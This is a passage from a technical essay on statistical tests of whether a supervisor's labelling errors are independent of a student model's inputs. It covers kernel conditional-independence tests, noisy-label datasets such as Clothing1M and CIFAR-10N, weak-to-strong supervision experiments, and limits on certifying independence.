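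The wild bootstrap works because random signs remove any agreement between items without changing the size of each term. If there is a real leak, the original statistic is unusually large compared with the versions computed with random signs.

Zhang et al. tested the first two methods on simulated data with 200 or 400 items, up to five variables in C and 1,000 repetitions. Simulating the threshold gave false-alarm rates very close to the nominal 1 and 5 per cent, and the gamma approximation gave slightly more false alarms. He et al. call the gamma approximation conservative, meaning that it gives too few. Whether it gives too many or too few probably depends on the data and the version of the statistic.

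KCI's generality makes it less sensitive when all the relations are linear and the noise is normal. Zhang and colleagues found that it then missed far more dependences than the classical test of partial correlation, with a similar false-alarm rate.

They also warned that the regressions need careful tuning. If the length scale on C or the ridge parameter is too large, the predictions miss real patterns and the test gives false alarms. If they are too small, the regression fits the noise and the test misses leaks. Later users have often had trouble with false alarms, and none of the three thresholds corrects for poor regressions.

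### Misfits that cannot cancel

Given the true embeddings, a kernel test escapes the theorem on continuous C, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating them. The test that He and colleagues use to prove this, with Gaussian kernels, rejects when KCI exceeds

32·√(ln(1/α)/(n−1)).

This threshold is too high for practical use. At the 5 per cent level with 1,000 items, it is about 1.75, but the true value of KCI with these kernels never exceeds 1.

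To see how estimation errors cause false alarms, let Δ_S(C) and Δ_V(C) be the misfits of the two regressions, and let b(C) be their product. With linear kernels and no leak, KCI averages

average of k_C(C,C′)·b(C)·b(C′),

where C and C′ belong to two separate items. Regression misfits usually change smoothly with C, so items with similar C have similar values of b. Their product is positive whether b itself is positive or negative, and the test takes this for a leak.

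Auditors often train the two regressions on separate data from the items they test, and sometimes on separate data from each other. This makes the misfits independent of the noise in the tested items. It can also make the sign of b unpredictable, but the sign does not matter. If one prediction is 0.1 too high and the other is 0.1 too low, b is −0.01, and a pair of such items with the same C adds 0.0001. The pair would add the same amount if both predictions were 0.1 too high. This is why He and colleagues warn that sample splitting alone does not solve the problem.

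The covariance test sometimes avoids these false alarms because misfits in different parts of the data can cancel. Suppose there is no leak, the products of residuals have unit variance, and b is 0.01 for the weaker half of the essays and −0.01 for the stronger half. With 40,000 essays, the covariance test still has a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent for a kernel test that compares essays only within each half. The same kernel would let the kernel test detect a leak that reverses between the halves.

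More data can therefore make a kernel test worse, as it does with residual tests. The threshold for KCI shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a fixed bias eventually exceeds it. He and colleagues conclude that KCI's bias must shrink faster than 1/n, and that the extra variance from the misfits must meet a similar condition. If k_C is at most 1, the bias is no larger than the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors. Both conditions hold if that product shrinks faster than 1/n, which is the same requirement as for the covariance test. The requirement is harder to meet for KCI because the errors cover every feature in the embeddings.

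*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) proves that the wild bootstrap works if the training sets grow fast enough relative to the number of tested items, n. Even in the smoothest case the paper considers, the training sets must grow faster than n². Ignoring constants, 200 tested items would need more than 40,000 training items. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the training sets in the paper's simulations were at most ten times as large as the test set.

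Kernel methods have the advantage over shuffling within bins that they do not need smoothness in total variation. For example, if a supervisor's impression exactly equals the quality score, impressions of 0.600 and 0.601 are almost identical under a Gaussian kernel, so the embedding changes smoothly and a regression can learn it.

### Choosing the kernel on C

Earlier kernel tests reused a kernel from one of the regressions as k_C. He and colleagues show with a simulation that this can be a poor choice. In their set-up, C is standard normal and

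S = cos(C) + 0.1·r_S,  V = exp(C) + 0.1·r_V,

where r_S and r_V are normal noise with unit variance. Without a leak, the two noise terms are independent. With a leak, their correlation given C is sin(βC), which is positive for some values of C and negative for others. Its average is zero, so the covariance test cannot detect it.

Linear kernels on S and V are enough here, so power depends on the length scale ℓ of the Gaussian kernel on C. If ℓ is too large, the test averages over positive and negative correlations. If it is too small, hardly any pairs of items count. For β = 2, and with the noise rescaled to unit variance, He and colleagues' formula gives these values of KCI:

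| Length scale ℓ | KCI under the leak |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.0007 |

The best length scale depends on how quickly the leak changes with C, which may be unrelated to how quickly the averages of S and V change. A kernel that is good for predicting handwriting from quality may therefore be bad for detecting a leak.

He and colleagues choose k_C by maximising the ratio of KCI to its estimated standard deviation on the training data, since this ratio largely determines the test's power. They then run the test on separate items. In simulations with β = 3 and 200 tested items, the standard KCI test often missed the leak, while the version with the chosen kernel rarely did.

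But this method can also select a kernel that is good at detecting the regressions' errors. The regressions make the same errors on the test items as on the training items, so a kernel that detects them in training will detect them again in the test. He and colleagues varied the length scale over 500 simulated data sets without a leak. With 200 training items, the false-alarm rate rose sharply over a range of length scales that the selection method tends to favour. With 1,000 training items, the rate stayed under control at every length scale.

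Ordinary independence tests don't have this problem, because shuffling gives them an exact threshold for any kernel chosen on separate data.

In a second experiment, C had three coordinates. In the shared version, the averages of S and V and the correlation between their noise terms all depended on the first coordinate. In the separate version, each depended on a different coordinate. He and colleagues used 200 training items, 200 test items, β = 2 and a kernel chosen for power, and repeated each test 100 times at a nominal level of 5 per cent:

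| Set-up | False-alarm rate | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinate | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Separate coordinates | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Misfits in the shared version are functions of the same number, so they are more likely to be large on the same items. The evidence for excess false alarms is weaker for separate coordinates. If the true rate were 5 per cent, ten or more false alarms in 100 tests would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

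In the shared version, choosing the kernel for power slightly reduced false alarms, probably because the chosen kernel ignored the two irrelevant coordinates. In the separate version, it could increase them when the regressions had not been trained for long enough.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar selection method in *Practical Kernel Selection for Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test*. According to He and colleagues, it tunes the kernels on S and V as well and sets the threshold with the gamma approximation. It gives fewer false alarms than their own method but misses substantially more leaks.

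### Leaving out a regression, or splitting it

Daudin's theorem still holds if the auditor subtracts the prediction from only one of the two variables. Pogodin and co-authors used this to develop CIRCE, which predicts V from C but leaves S as it is. They designed it as a penalty for training neural networks. In that setting S would be a representation that keeps changing, so an auditor who also predicted S from C would have to refit that regression repeatedly.

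CIRCE is usually a poor test. With linear kernels, it multiplies the misfit in V by the average of S given C instead of by the misfit in S. If that average is 0.6 and the misfit in V is 0.1, b is 0.06, whereas multiplying by a misfit of 0.1 in S would give 0.01. The uncorrected variation in S also makes real leaks harder to detect.

Pogodin and colleagues tested this on data in which C was a point on a circle, and S and V were each that point plus a little noise. CIRCE reached the intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent only when it had 1,000 training items for predicting V. As the training set grew, the share of leaks it missed approached 90 per cent. With 100 training items, the generalised covariance measure had the intended false-alarm rate and missed almost no leaks.

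Pogodin and colleagues' main proposal, SplitKCI, keeps both regressions but fits the one for S twice, on separate halves of its training data. For each pair of items, the auditor uses the first fit to calculate one item's residuals and the second fit for the other's. The random errors of the two fits are independent, so their product averages zero over possible training sets, leaving only the systematic error from the ridge penalty. Halving the data for each fit at most doubles the bound on this systematic error.

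In Pogodin and colleagues' upper bounds on the bias, a term with a constant of 5,184 disappears when the auditor uses SplitKCI instead of KCI. They caution that such constants are unlikely to be tight, so the real improvement is probably much smaller.

The auditor can also use simpler kernels to predict S, because the test remains valid in principle even if this regression is wrong, provided that the regression for V is accurate. Extra pairs of C and V help make it accurate. If C is content that the student is allowed to see, these pairs take very little work to collect, because the designer can produce the view of any item without asking the supervisor to label it.

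In their simulations, SplitKCI gave fewer false alarms than KCI, but its false-alarm rate did not always fall to 5 per cent. One set-up had a leak in which the noise in S was the square of the noise in V. The covariance test almost never detected this leak, while both kernel tests usually did. The kernel tests' power fell slightly as the training sets grew, because some of their detections with smaller training sets had come from bias.

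In another set-up, with 40 variables in C and 200 tested items, both kernel tests exceeded the intended false-alarm rate but performed much better than the covariance test. The choice between kernel and residual tests therefore depends on the data, even when false alarms are the main concern.

Pogodin and colleagues also used car insurance data from four American states to test whether prices were independent of an area's minority population given drivers' risk. To check false alarms, they divided the risk scores into 20 clusters and shuffled prices within each cluster. KCI and SplitKCI both rejected independence about 5 per cent of the time on the shuffled data, and in every state on the real data.

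### Random forests instead of ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression is slow on large data sets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of items. It also needs a length scale for each variable in C and a ridge parameter. Bergen and colleagues therefore developed the generalised kernel covariance measure (GKCM), which works with any regression method that can predict a feature list.

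The main version uses a random forest. Each tree repeatedly splits the data by C, choosing splits that make the features of S as similar as possible within each group. To predict the features at a new value of C, the forest takes a weighted average over the training items that fall in the same groups. As in ridge regression, this requires only similarities between cues.

GKCM leaves out k_C, which avoids the extra false alarms that come from comparing only items with similar C. But the test then misses leaks that average to zero, such as the one between neatness and formality.

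Bergen and colleagues give conditions under which the test has uniform level over a class of distributions. The main condition is again that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, now uniformly over the class. They have not yet shown that particular families of distributions meet the conditions.

Simulations with seven variables in C, between 500 and 2,000 items and 100 repetitions compared GKCM with six other tests. In three of the four leak-free designs, GKCM with random forests had a false-alarm rate close to 5 per cent at every sample size, while each of the other tests gave too many false alarms in several cases. In the fourth design, S and V both followed the same sine wave. GKCM's false-alarm rate approached 5 per cent as the sample grew, but most of the other tests gave a false alarm every time, even with 2,000 items.

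Part of this advantage came from poor settings in the other tests. When Bergen and colleagues tuned the ridge parameter, the kernel tests based on ridge regression had roughly correct false-alarm rates in two designs and slightly high ones in the third, but they still failed on the sine wave. With different forest settings, the projected covariance measure had nearly the right rate on the sine wave at all sample sizes, and did better there than GKCM.

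The tests' relative power also depended on the type of leak. The generalised covariance measure was best at detecting a small linear effect. With the original settings, GKCM with random forests did at least as well as every other test on two nonlinear effects, one of which changed only the variability of V. After tuning, the ridge-based versions detected the linear effect and one of the nonlinear ones about as often.

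### Texts and images

Kernels can compare texts and images as easily as numbers, which makes these tests attractive for checking a student's view. But the results need care, as an experiment with face photographs shows. Yi Zhang and co-authors tested whether a full photograph gives more information about a person's age than the same photograph with one region masked, and He and colleagues repeated the study. Age corresponds to the cue, the full photograph to the view, and the masked photograph to the allowed content, C.

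With a network already trained on a large collection of images, the test did not reject independence at the 5 per cent level, which suggested that the masked region added no information about age. He and colleagues then trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region they masked. Nobody knows whether each region carries extra information about age, so some of the lower p-values may be correct detections. But an auditor who sees only one of these results could mistake an effect of the network's quality for a property of the photographs.

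Text or images in C are the hardest case, because the regression has to predict the cue from hundreds of coordinates. The simulations by Zhang, He, Pogodin, Bergen and their colleagues used between one and 40 variables in C, so their false-alarm rates are weak evidence about this case. If C is a single quality score and only the view is a text embedding, the regressions are easier because they predict each feature from one number.

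High dimensions also affect the kernel on the view. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and ℓ is set to the typical distance between two items, a common choice. About two thirds of all pairs then have similarities between 0.59 and 0.62. Over this range, the Gaussian kernel is almost linear, so the test loses most of its ability to detect nonlinear leaks. Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, which spread the similarities out. An auditor can check the spread before running the test.

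An auditor can also measure the false-alarm rate on their own embeddings by shuffling the cues among items with similar C and rerunning the whole procedure, as Pogodin and colleagues did with the insurance data. A high rejection rate on the shuffled data would show that the regressions are not good enough. A rate near 5 per cent is less conclusive, because shuffling removes any fine relation between the cue and C, and the real relation may be harder to learn than the one that remains.

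## What happened when the condition was checked on real labels

Most checks on real labels use the easiest setting, where the truth is a class and the theorem on continuous C does not apply. Researchers who looked for a link between the supervisor's errors and the input nearly always found one. But they calculated some p-values as if repeated measurements were independent, and in most studies the supervisor and the student saw the same thing.

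### Agreement that is too close

One check mainly requires counting how often a trained student agrees with its supervisor on new items. If label errors are class-conditional, no student can predict the supervisor's labels better than by guessing the most common label for each item's true class. Chen and colleagues used this limit as a test in their 2021 paper on label noise.

Let w(p) be the share of items in class p, and M(p,q) the probability that an item of class p gets the label q. Within a class, the student's prediction f(V) is independent of the label, so

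P(f(V)=L) = Σₚ w(p) · Σ_q P(f(V)=q | Y=p) · M(p,q)
≤ Σₚ w(p) · max_q M(p,q).

The inner sum is a weighted average of the label probabilities for class p, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The student's error against the labels is therefore at least 1 − Σₚ w(p)·max_q M(p,q), no matter how large the student is or how long it trains.

If the correct label is the most common one in every class, no student can agree with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. In the running example, with a=0.9, b=0.3 and equal numbers of true and false answers, the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, so any student must disagree with it on at least 20 per cent of new items, apart from chance variation.

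Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, a collection of a million photographs from shopping websites. A program had labelled them with 14 classes using keywords in the surrounding text. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on a random 500,000 of the photographs and tested it on the rest. If the label noise were class-conditional, the lowest possible error would be 0.3817, but the network's error was 0.1605. It matched 84 per cent of the labels, although only about 62 per cent of all the labels are correct.

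Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent yes-or-no results can fall below its expected value. The probability of a shortfall of at least ε is no more than exp(−2mε²). With m = 500,000 and ε = 0.2212, the exponent is about −48,900, which gives a probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. (The paper's text calls 0.1605 an accuracy, but the formula treats it as an error rate, and the argument works only on that reading.)

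This tiny probability accounts only for chance in the sampling of the test photographs. The calculation treats M and the class shares as known, but both are estimates. The collection's creators had corrected about 72,000 labels by hand and published a table of how often each class received each label. Chen and colleagues used that table for M and estimated the class shares from 14,000 of the corrected photographs.

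Sampling error in M is too small to matter. Even if M came from only 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the 0.3817 figure would be about 1.5 percentage points, while the gap is 22 points. Taking the largest estimated entry for each class also tends to overstate the true maximum, which makes the test slightly more conservative.

Systematic errors are a more serious worry. The corrected photographs may have had worse labels than the rest, but this would explain the result only if about 84 per cent of the labels in the full collection were correct, rather than 62 per cent. Sellers may also post several photographs of one garment with the same text. A random split puts some of these in each half, so the network could remember a wrong label from training and repeat it in testing. For this alone to explain the result, about 58 per cent of the test photographs would need a matching photograph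 in the training half, and the network would have to copy the label every time. I think the rejection is safe, but 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰ is not a sensible measure of how confident we should be in it.

The same limit applies to language models. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that their students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which they took as a sign that the students were imitating errors. For yes-or-no questions, the observation also contradicts class-conditional noise, provided the supervisor is right more than half the time in each class. They did not present it as a formal test.

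Testing for close agreement detects a leak only if the leak changes the best guess about the supervisor's verdict. Suppose the supervisor accepts polished false answers 45 per cent of the time and unpolished ones 22.5 per cent. If a third of the false answers are polished, b is still 0.3. But "reject" is the best guess for both kinds, so even a student that uses the leak cannot get its error below 20 per cent, and the test misses the leak. The test can also miss a larger leak if the student is a poor judge of the truth, because its other mistakes keep its agreement with the supervisor low.

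### Errors that cluster

An auditor with the true label of every item can look directly at where the errors fall. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, made this possible for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as trucks, cats and deer. They paid 747 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to label the photographs, with three workers for each one. A single worker's label was wrong about 18 per cent of the time, taking the original labels as the truth. Wei and colleagues call the new labels CIFAR-10N and tested them as follows:

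1. Train a network on the original labels, and use its internal representation to divide each class into five clusters of similar photographs.
2. For each cluster, calculate the share of workers' labels that fall in each of the ten classes. This list of shares is the cluster's transition vector.
3. Generate artificial labels with the workers' average confusion rates for each class but no further dependence on the photograph, and calculate their transition vectors.
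4. For each cluster, measure the squared distance between the human and artificial vectors. For comparison, measure the distance between artificial vectors from two different clusterings.
5. Repeat this ten times, with random changes to the photographs that alter the clusters, and compare the two sets of distances with a t-test.

If the workers' errors depended only on the true class, the human vectors should look like the artificial ones. The t-test gave a p-value of 1.8×10⁻³⁶. When Wei and colleagues tested each of the ten classes separately, only "automobile" had a p-value above 0.05.

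The ten repeats use the same photographs and the same human labels, so they are far from independent. With 50 clusters, ten repeats give 500 distances of each kind. If these distances were independent, the reported p-value of 10⁻³⁶ would correspond to a t-statistic of about 13. If the repeats were exact copies, the correct t-statistic would be 13/√10, which is about 4, and the p-value would be about 0.0001. The correct p-value is probably between these two. The evidence is still strong, but much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

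The comparison in step 4 may also have a problem. Wei and colleagues compare artificial vectors from "the same synthetic noise but different clustering result". If this means they reused one set of artificial labels, the distances between artificial vectors leave out most of the chance variation between two sets of labels. The distances between human and artificial vectors include it, so the test could reject the hypothesis that the workers' errors were class-conditional even if it were true.

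Shuffling the workers' labels within each class would avoid both problems. An auditor would cluster the photographs once and compare the differences between clusters with those in the shuffled data. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned batches of photographs to workers, so a careless worker was no more likely to get one kind of truck than another. The shuffle would therefore still be valid even though each worker's errors tend to be similar.

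Wei and colleagues also collected one label for each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-100. About 40 per cent of these labels, called CIFAR-100N, were wrong. The overall p-value was 5.2×10⁻¹⁶, and about 50 of the 100 classes had a p-value below 0.05. If the test were valid and no class had a leak, about five classes would have a p-value that low by chance.

The labels in the other 50 or so classes are consistent with class-conditional noise, and Wei and colleagues conclude that errors in some classes may not depend on the photograph. But a CIFAR-100N cluster holds about 100 photographs, compared with about 1,000 in CIFAR-10N, so the test could easily have missed dependence of the same size.

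Some of the rejections may also reflect faults in the "true" labels. Some CIFAR-100 photographs show a man holding a flatfish. Their official label is "flatfish", but workers tend to choose "man". The test counts "man" as an error predictable from the photograph, although both labels are reasonable.

Researchers still disagree about how widely to apply these findings. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the Clothing1M result as confirmation that label noise depends on the individual item. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes class-dependent noise as common in crowdsourced image labelling, because workers confuse similar classes. CIFAR-10N workers did often confuse trucks with automobiles. But some trucks look more like cars than others do, so confusion between similar classes is a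 reason to expect the errors to depend on the photograph.

### The same error rate with different errors

Rejecting independence does not show that the student suffers. To measure the harm, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the workers' labels and on artificial labels with the same confusion rates. They then tested both on correctly labelled photographs:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with artificial errors | Accuracy with workers' errors |
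|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever a worker gave one | 40% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker | 40% | 56.7% | 55.5% |

With correct CIFAR-10 labels, the network reached 92.9 per cent accuracy. When 17 per cent of the labels were wrong, errors unrelated to the photograph therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, while real errors lowered it by about eight. For CIFAR-100N, the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs.

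These results are for ordinary training. Wei and colleagues also tried methods designed for noisy labels, and some nearly closed the gap. One method, ELR, did slightly better on the workers' CIFAR-10N labels than on the artificial ones. The damage from a leak therefore depends on the student's training method as well as its inputs.

Burns and colleagues had the same question about language models in 2023, and they controlled how easily the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors. They took a model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each item in SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisors and students were simple linear classifiers that used this representation. Each supervisor could use only the first k features, while its student could use those and more. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 items with correct labels, then had them label another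 13,000 for the students. There were three versions of the experiment:

- **Fully imitable errors.** The student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's judgements, because it had all of the supervisor's features. It was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Random errors.** Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than the labels.
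- **Mixed errors.** They added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

In the mixed version, the student averaged out the random errors but reproduced the ones it could predict, as the noise formula implies. Even in the first version, the students imitated the supervisor imperfectly, probably because they were trained on limited data with a mild penalty on large weights.

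Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on labels with equal error rates but different patterns of error. In some sets, they flipped the labels of the longest or shortest questions, and in others, the labels of questions on which a strong model was least sure or most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely. They learned errors on the longest questions, which are easy to recognise, much faster than they learned errors from a real weak model.

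The most extreme leak was a sentence at the end of each question that gave the supervisor's verdict. On average across the tasks, ordinary training recovered about 20 per cent of the performance gap between supervisor and strong model without this sentence, and 0.2 per cent with it. A training method that discourages imitation by rewarding confident disagreement with the supervisor recovered about 80 per cent without the sentence, but only about 5 per cent with it.

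### Errors that supervisor and student share

Real supervisors rarely announce their verdicts, so later work has looked at how far two models' errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score that they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree, on average, on 0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.2 = 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

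Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they had been more similar to their supervisor before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so similarity explained about 12 per cent of the remaining variation. The 180 training runs reuse seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent experiments would.

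A positive κ does not by itself refute the independence condition, because the score ignores the true class. Suppose a test has equal numbers of true and false answers, and two models each misjudge 40 per cent of the true ones and none of the false ones. Even if their errors are independent within each class, the models agree on 52 per cent of true answers and all false ones, or 76 per cent overall. Both models are 80 per cent accurate, so κ is 0.25. An auditor would have to calculate agreement separately for true and false answers.

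Goel and colleagues come closest to measuring copying directly in a second analysis, which uses test items with known answers. They trained another copy of each student on correct labels and selected the items that this copy got right and the supervisor got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9 per cent of these items correctly. These were yes-or-no questions, so the students repeated the supervisor's error on the remaining 28 per cent or so.

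The students' error rate on the whole test set was 17.5 per cent. The selected items should have been easier than average for them, because the copy trained on correct labels got all of them right. A higher error rate on those items suggests that the students were learning the supervisor's mistakes, though a comparison within each class would be more convincing. Goel and colleagues used the training method that encourages confident disagreement, so ordinary training might have led the students to copy more of those mistakes.

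The same set of labels can pass on a supervisor's knowledge as well as its errors. The students were right on 42.2 per cent of the items that their supervisor got right and the copy trained on correct labels got wrong.

It is unclear whether copying will become more or less common as models improve. In the 2023 experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warned that future models, trained on large amounts of human writing, may be very good at predicting human errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Comparing several supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share, as Li and Cai showed for numerical labels.

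Most later work on weak supervisors measures the student's overall accuracy or studies copying in theory. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels remain worse than those trained on correct ones, and proposes learning when to trust the supervisor. But an accuracy gap alone does not establish copying, because random errors also slow learning when data are limited. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, like Li and Cai, that linear students inherit only part of the supervisor's error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and unlabelled data that share a misleading pattern the student can also detect, such as one tied to demographic group.

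### When the supervisor saw something else

The Mechanical Turk workers saw the same photographs that the networks later learned from, and the language models read the same questions as their supervisors. Whatever misled the supervisors was therefore also in the students' inputs, so it is not surprising that the students could predict the errors.

In Clothing1M, by contrast, the labelling program used only the text around each photograph, and the network received only the picture. The condition still failed by a wide margin, even though the supervisor's evidence was hidden from the student. This is probably because a picture carries a good deal of information about the text beside it. For example, a thick knitted jacket may look like the garments that sellers call sweaters, and a network could learn that pattern without the text.

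Blum and Mitchell's web pages also have two views, page text and link text. Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, checked whether these views are independent given the class. Within each class, they trained a simple classifier to predict each feature of one view from the other view. If the views are independent, the classifier should be no more accurate than always guessing the feature's most common value. The largest improvement over that guess was about 15 percentage points.

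Du and colleagues call this "rather small", and it is small compared with most of their other results. But under exact independence there would be no improvement, though the largest of many results would still be above zero by chance. They did not test whether 15 points was more than chance would produce. Their measure also misses leaks through rare words. If a word appears on 2 per cent of pages, always guessing that it is absent is right 98 per cent of the time, so even perfect prediction improves on that guess by only 2 points.

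They also tried 600 random ways of dividing the features of 30 general-purpose datasets into two views. The largest improvement averaged 0.16 when co-training helped, 0.23 when it made no clear difference and 0.30 when it hurt. Co-training can therefore help even when the views are somewhat dependent, though less dependence was usually better.

An auditor with a small trusted set could mistake dependent views for independent ones. Co-training is meant for cases with few labels, so Du and colleagues repeated the exercise using only 3 to 18 labelled items from each dataset. They searched for the split of the features that made each view most predictive of the class and the two views most independent. In 28 of the 30 datasets, the chosen views appeared almost perfectly independent, because the classifiers could not detect dependence with so few items and the search favoured splits that happened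 to look independent. Co-training with these views helped on eight datasets and hurt on five. When the search used all the labels, co-training helped on 13 and hurt on one.

No published study appears to have deliberately withheld a supervisor's cues from a student and then tested whether the supervisor's errors were independent of the student's remaining inputs. Clothing1M and the web pages had separate views because of how people collected the data, and nobody tried to remove traces of one view from the other. The closest experiment put the supervisor's verdict at the end of each question, but the cue there was the label itself, and both models received the rest of the question.

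A direct test would need only two groups of annotators and a set of formatted answers to questions with known solutions. One group would judge the answers with their formatting, and the other would judge them as plain text. The student would receive only the plain text in both cases. Shuffling each group's labels separately among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones would test for a leak. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the dependence disappears when the supervisor's errors come from formatting that the student cannot see.

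## Why a passed test does not certify independence

The value of a passed test depends on the test's power. Suppose half the views that an auditor examines leak badly, and the test detects such a leak 30 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Leaky views then pass 70 per cent of the time and clean ones 95 per cent. Of the views that pass, 42 per cent leak, only slightly less than the 50 per cent before testing.

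A certificate of independence has to put an upper bound on the size of the leak. This is routine for a single simple feature. Suppose the supervisor judges 1,000 false answers with headings and 1,000 without, and accepts 30 per cent of each. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from −4 to +4 percentage points, so the auditor can certify that the difference is at most four points. For a whole text, the auditor cannot certify such a bound without further assumptions.

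### A complete leak that looks like a coin flip

A test can at best certify that the leak is below some positive amount, because at any sample size some leaks are too small to detect. If the student's views never repeat, a test cannot certify even that.

Suppose all the answers are false, so that the truth is fixed, and coin flips decide which ones have the cue. If each answer gets a fresh flip, the view carries no information about the cue. If instead a coin was flipped once for every possible view before any data arrived, and each answer gets the result recorded for its view, then the view determines the cue completely. But as long as no view occurs twice in the sample, every answer uses a different flip in both cases, so the data look exactly the same.

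To turn this into a proof, suppose a procedure sometimes certifies that the leak is below a chosen limit. Suppose also that it does so at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution whose leak exceeds that limit.

1. Draw a pool of M different views and flip a coin to fix the cue of each. If we sample n items from this pool with replacement, the leak is complete, so the procedure issues a certificate at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for every pool, and therefore on average over all pools.
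2. Now sample the n items without replacement. Averaged over all pools, this gives n fresh views with n fresh coin flips, which is the leak-free world.
3. The two ways of sampling differ only if the same member of the pool comes up twice, which has a probability of at most n(n−1)/(2M).

The procedure therefore certifies the leak-free world with probability at most 0.05 + n(n−1)/(2M). We can make the second term as small as we like by enlarging the pool, so a procedure that rarely certifies a complete leak must also rarely certify a view with no leak.

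The closest published proof is in Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020), which credits the construction to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. Her theorem is about confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no label given an item's features. The step from intervals to certificates of independence is not in her paper, but it uses the same pool and the same comparison between the two ways of sampling.

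Barber also calculates how long the intervals must be. Suppose the supervisor accepts 30 per cent of false answers whatever their view. If a 95 per cent interval for the chance of acceptance given the view has to be valid for every distribution, its average length must be at least 0.92, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, however much data the auditor collects. If the supervisor accepts only 1 per cent of false answers, the minimum falls to 0.1, because the view can carry little information about errors when they are rare.

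Repeated views would help. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the intervals can shrink towards zero only if most of the data comes from far fewer than n² different views. Knowing exactly how often each view occurs does not relax this limit, so a designer gains nothing here from unlimited unlabelled views.

### What data can show without assumptions

The proof does not apply to detecting dependence, so shuffling within classes still works for that purpose when C is a class. When C is continuous, Shah and Peters's theorem rules out detection without assumptions, and certification is also impossible for the simplest possible views.

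Suppose the view shows only whether an answer has headings, the cue is also yes or no, and C is a continuous quality score. Suppose we again cut the range of C into thin stripes, and flip one coin per stripe to decide whether the cue always matches the headings there or is always the opposite. Anyone who knows C and the results of the flips can read the cue from the headings. But if no two items share a stripe, headings and cues look like two unrelated coin flips, so a valid procedure can hardly ever certify that they are unrelated.

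| | Can an auditor detect a leak? | Can an auditor certify that it is small? |
|---|---|---|
| C is a class and V is one yes-or-no feature | Yes | Yes |
| C is a class and V is a text that never repeats | Yes | No |
| C is continuous | No | No |

The middle row has a well-known parallel in statistics. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studies quantities such as the number of peaks, or modes, in a distribution. Without assumptions about the distribution's shape, data can show with 95 per cent confidence that it has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because there could always be more peaks too small for the sample to reveal. Similarly, an auditor can put a lower limit on a leak but not an upper one.

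A weaker guarantee is possible, under which a procedure must, roughly, be wrong only finitely often as data accumulate. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) show that distributions with a single mode can be told apart from the rest in this sense, and they contrast this with Donoho's result. Something similar is possible for independence when C is a class: an auditor can run a shuffling test whose level falls slowly towards zero and declare the view clean whenever it passes. For any particular distribution, the verdict eventually becomes reliable. But nobody can tell whether a given sample is large enough for that, so no confidence level can be attached to a pass on that sample.

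Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a lower limit on it with 99 per cent confidence and no assumptions will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, where N is the number of items. For 1,000 items, this is about 27 bits. If a view reveals hundreds of bits about an annotator's notes, an auditor can therefore show that the leak is substantial but not how large it is. This restriction does not matter for a yes-or-no cue, which contains at most one bit.

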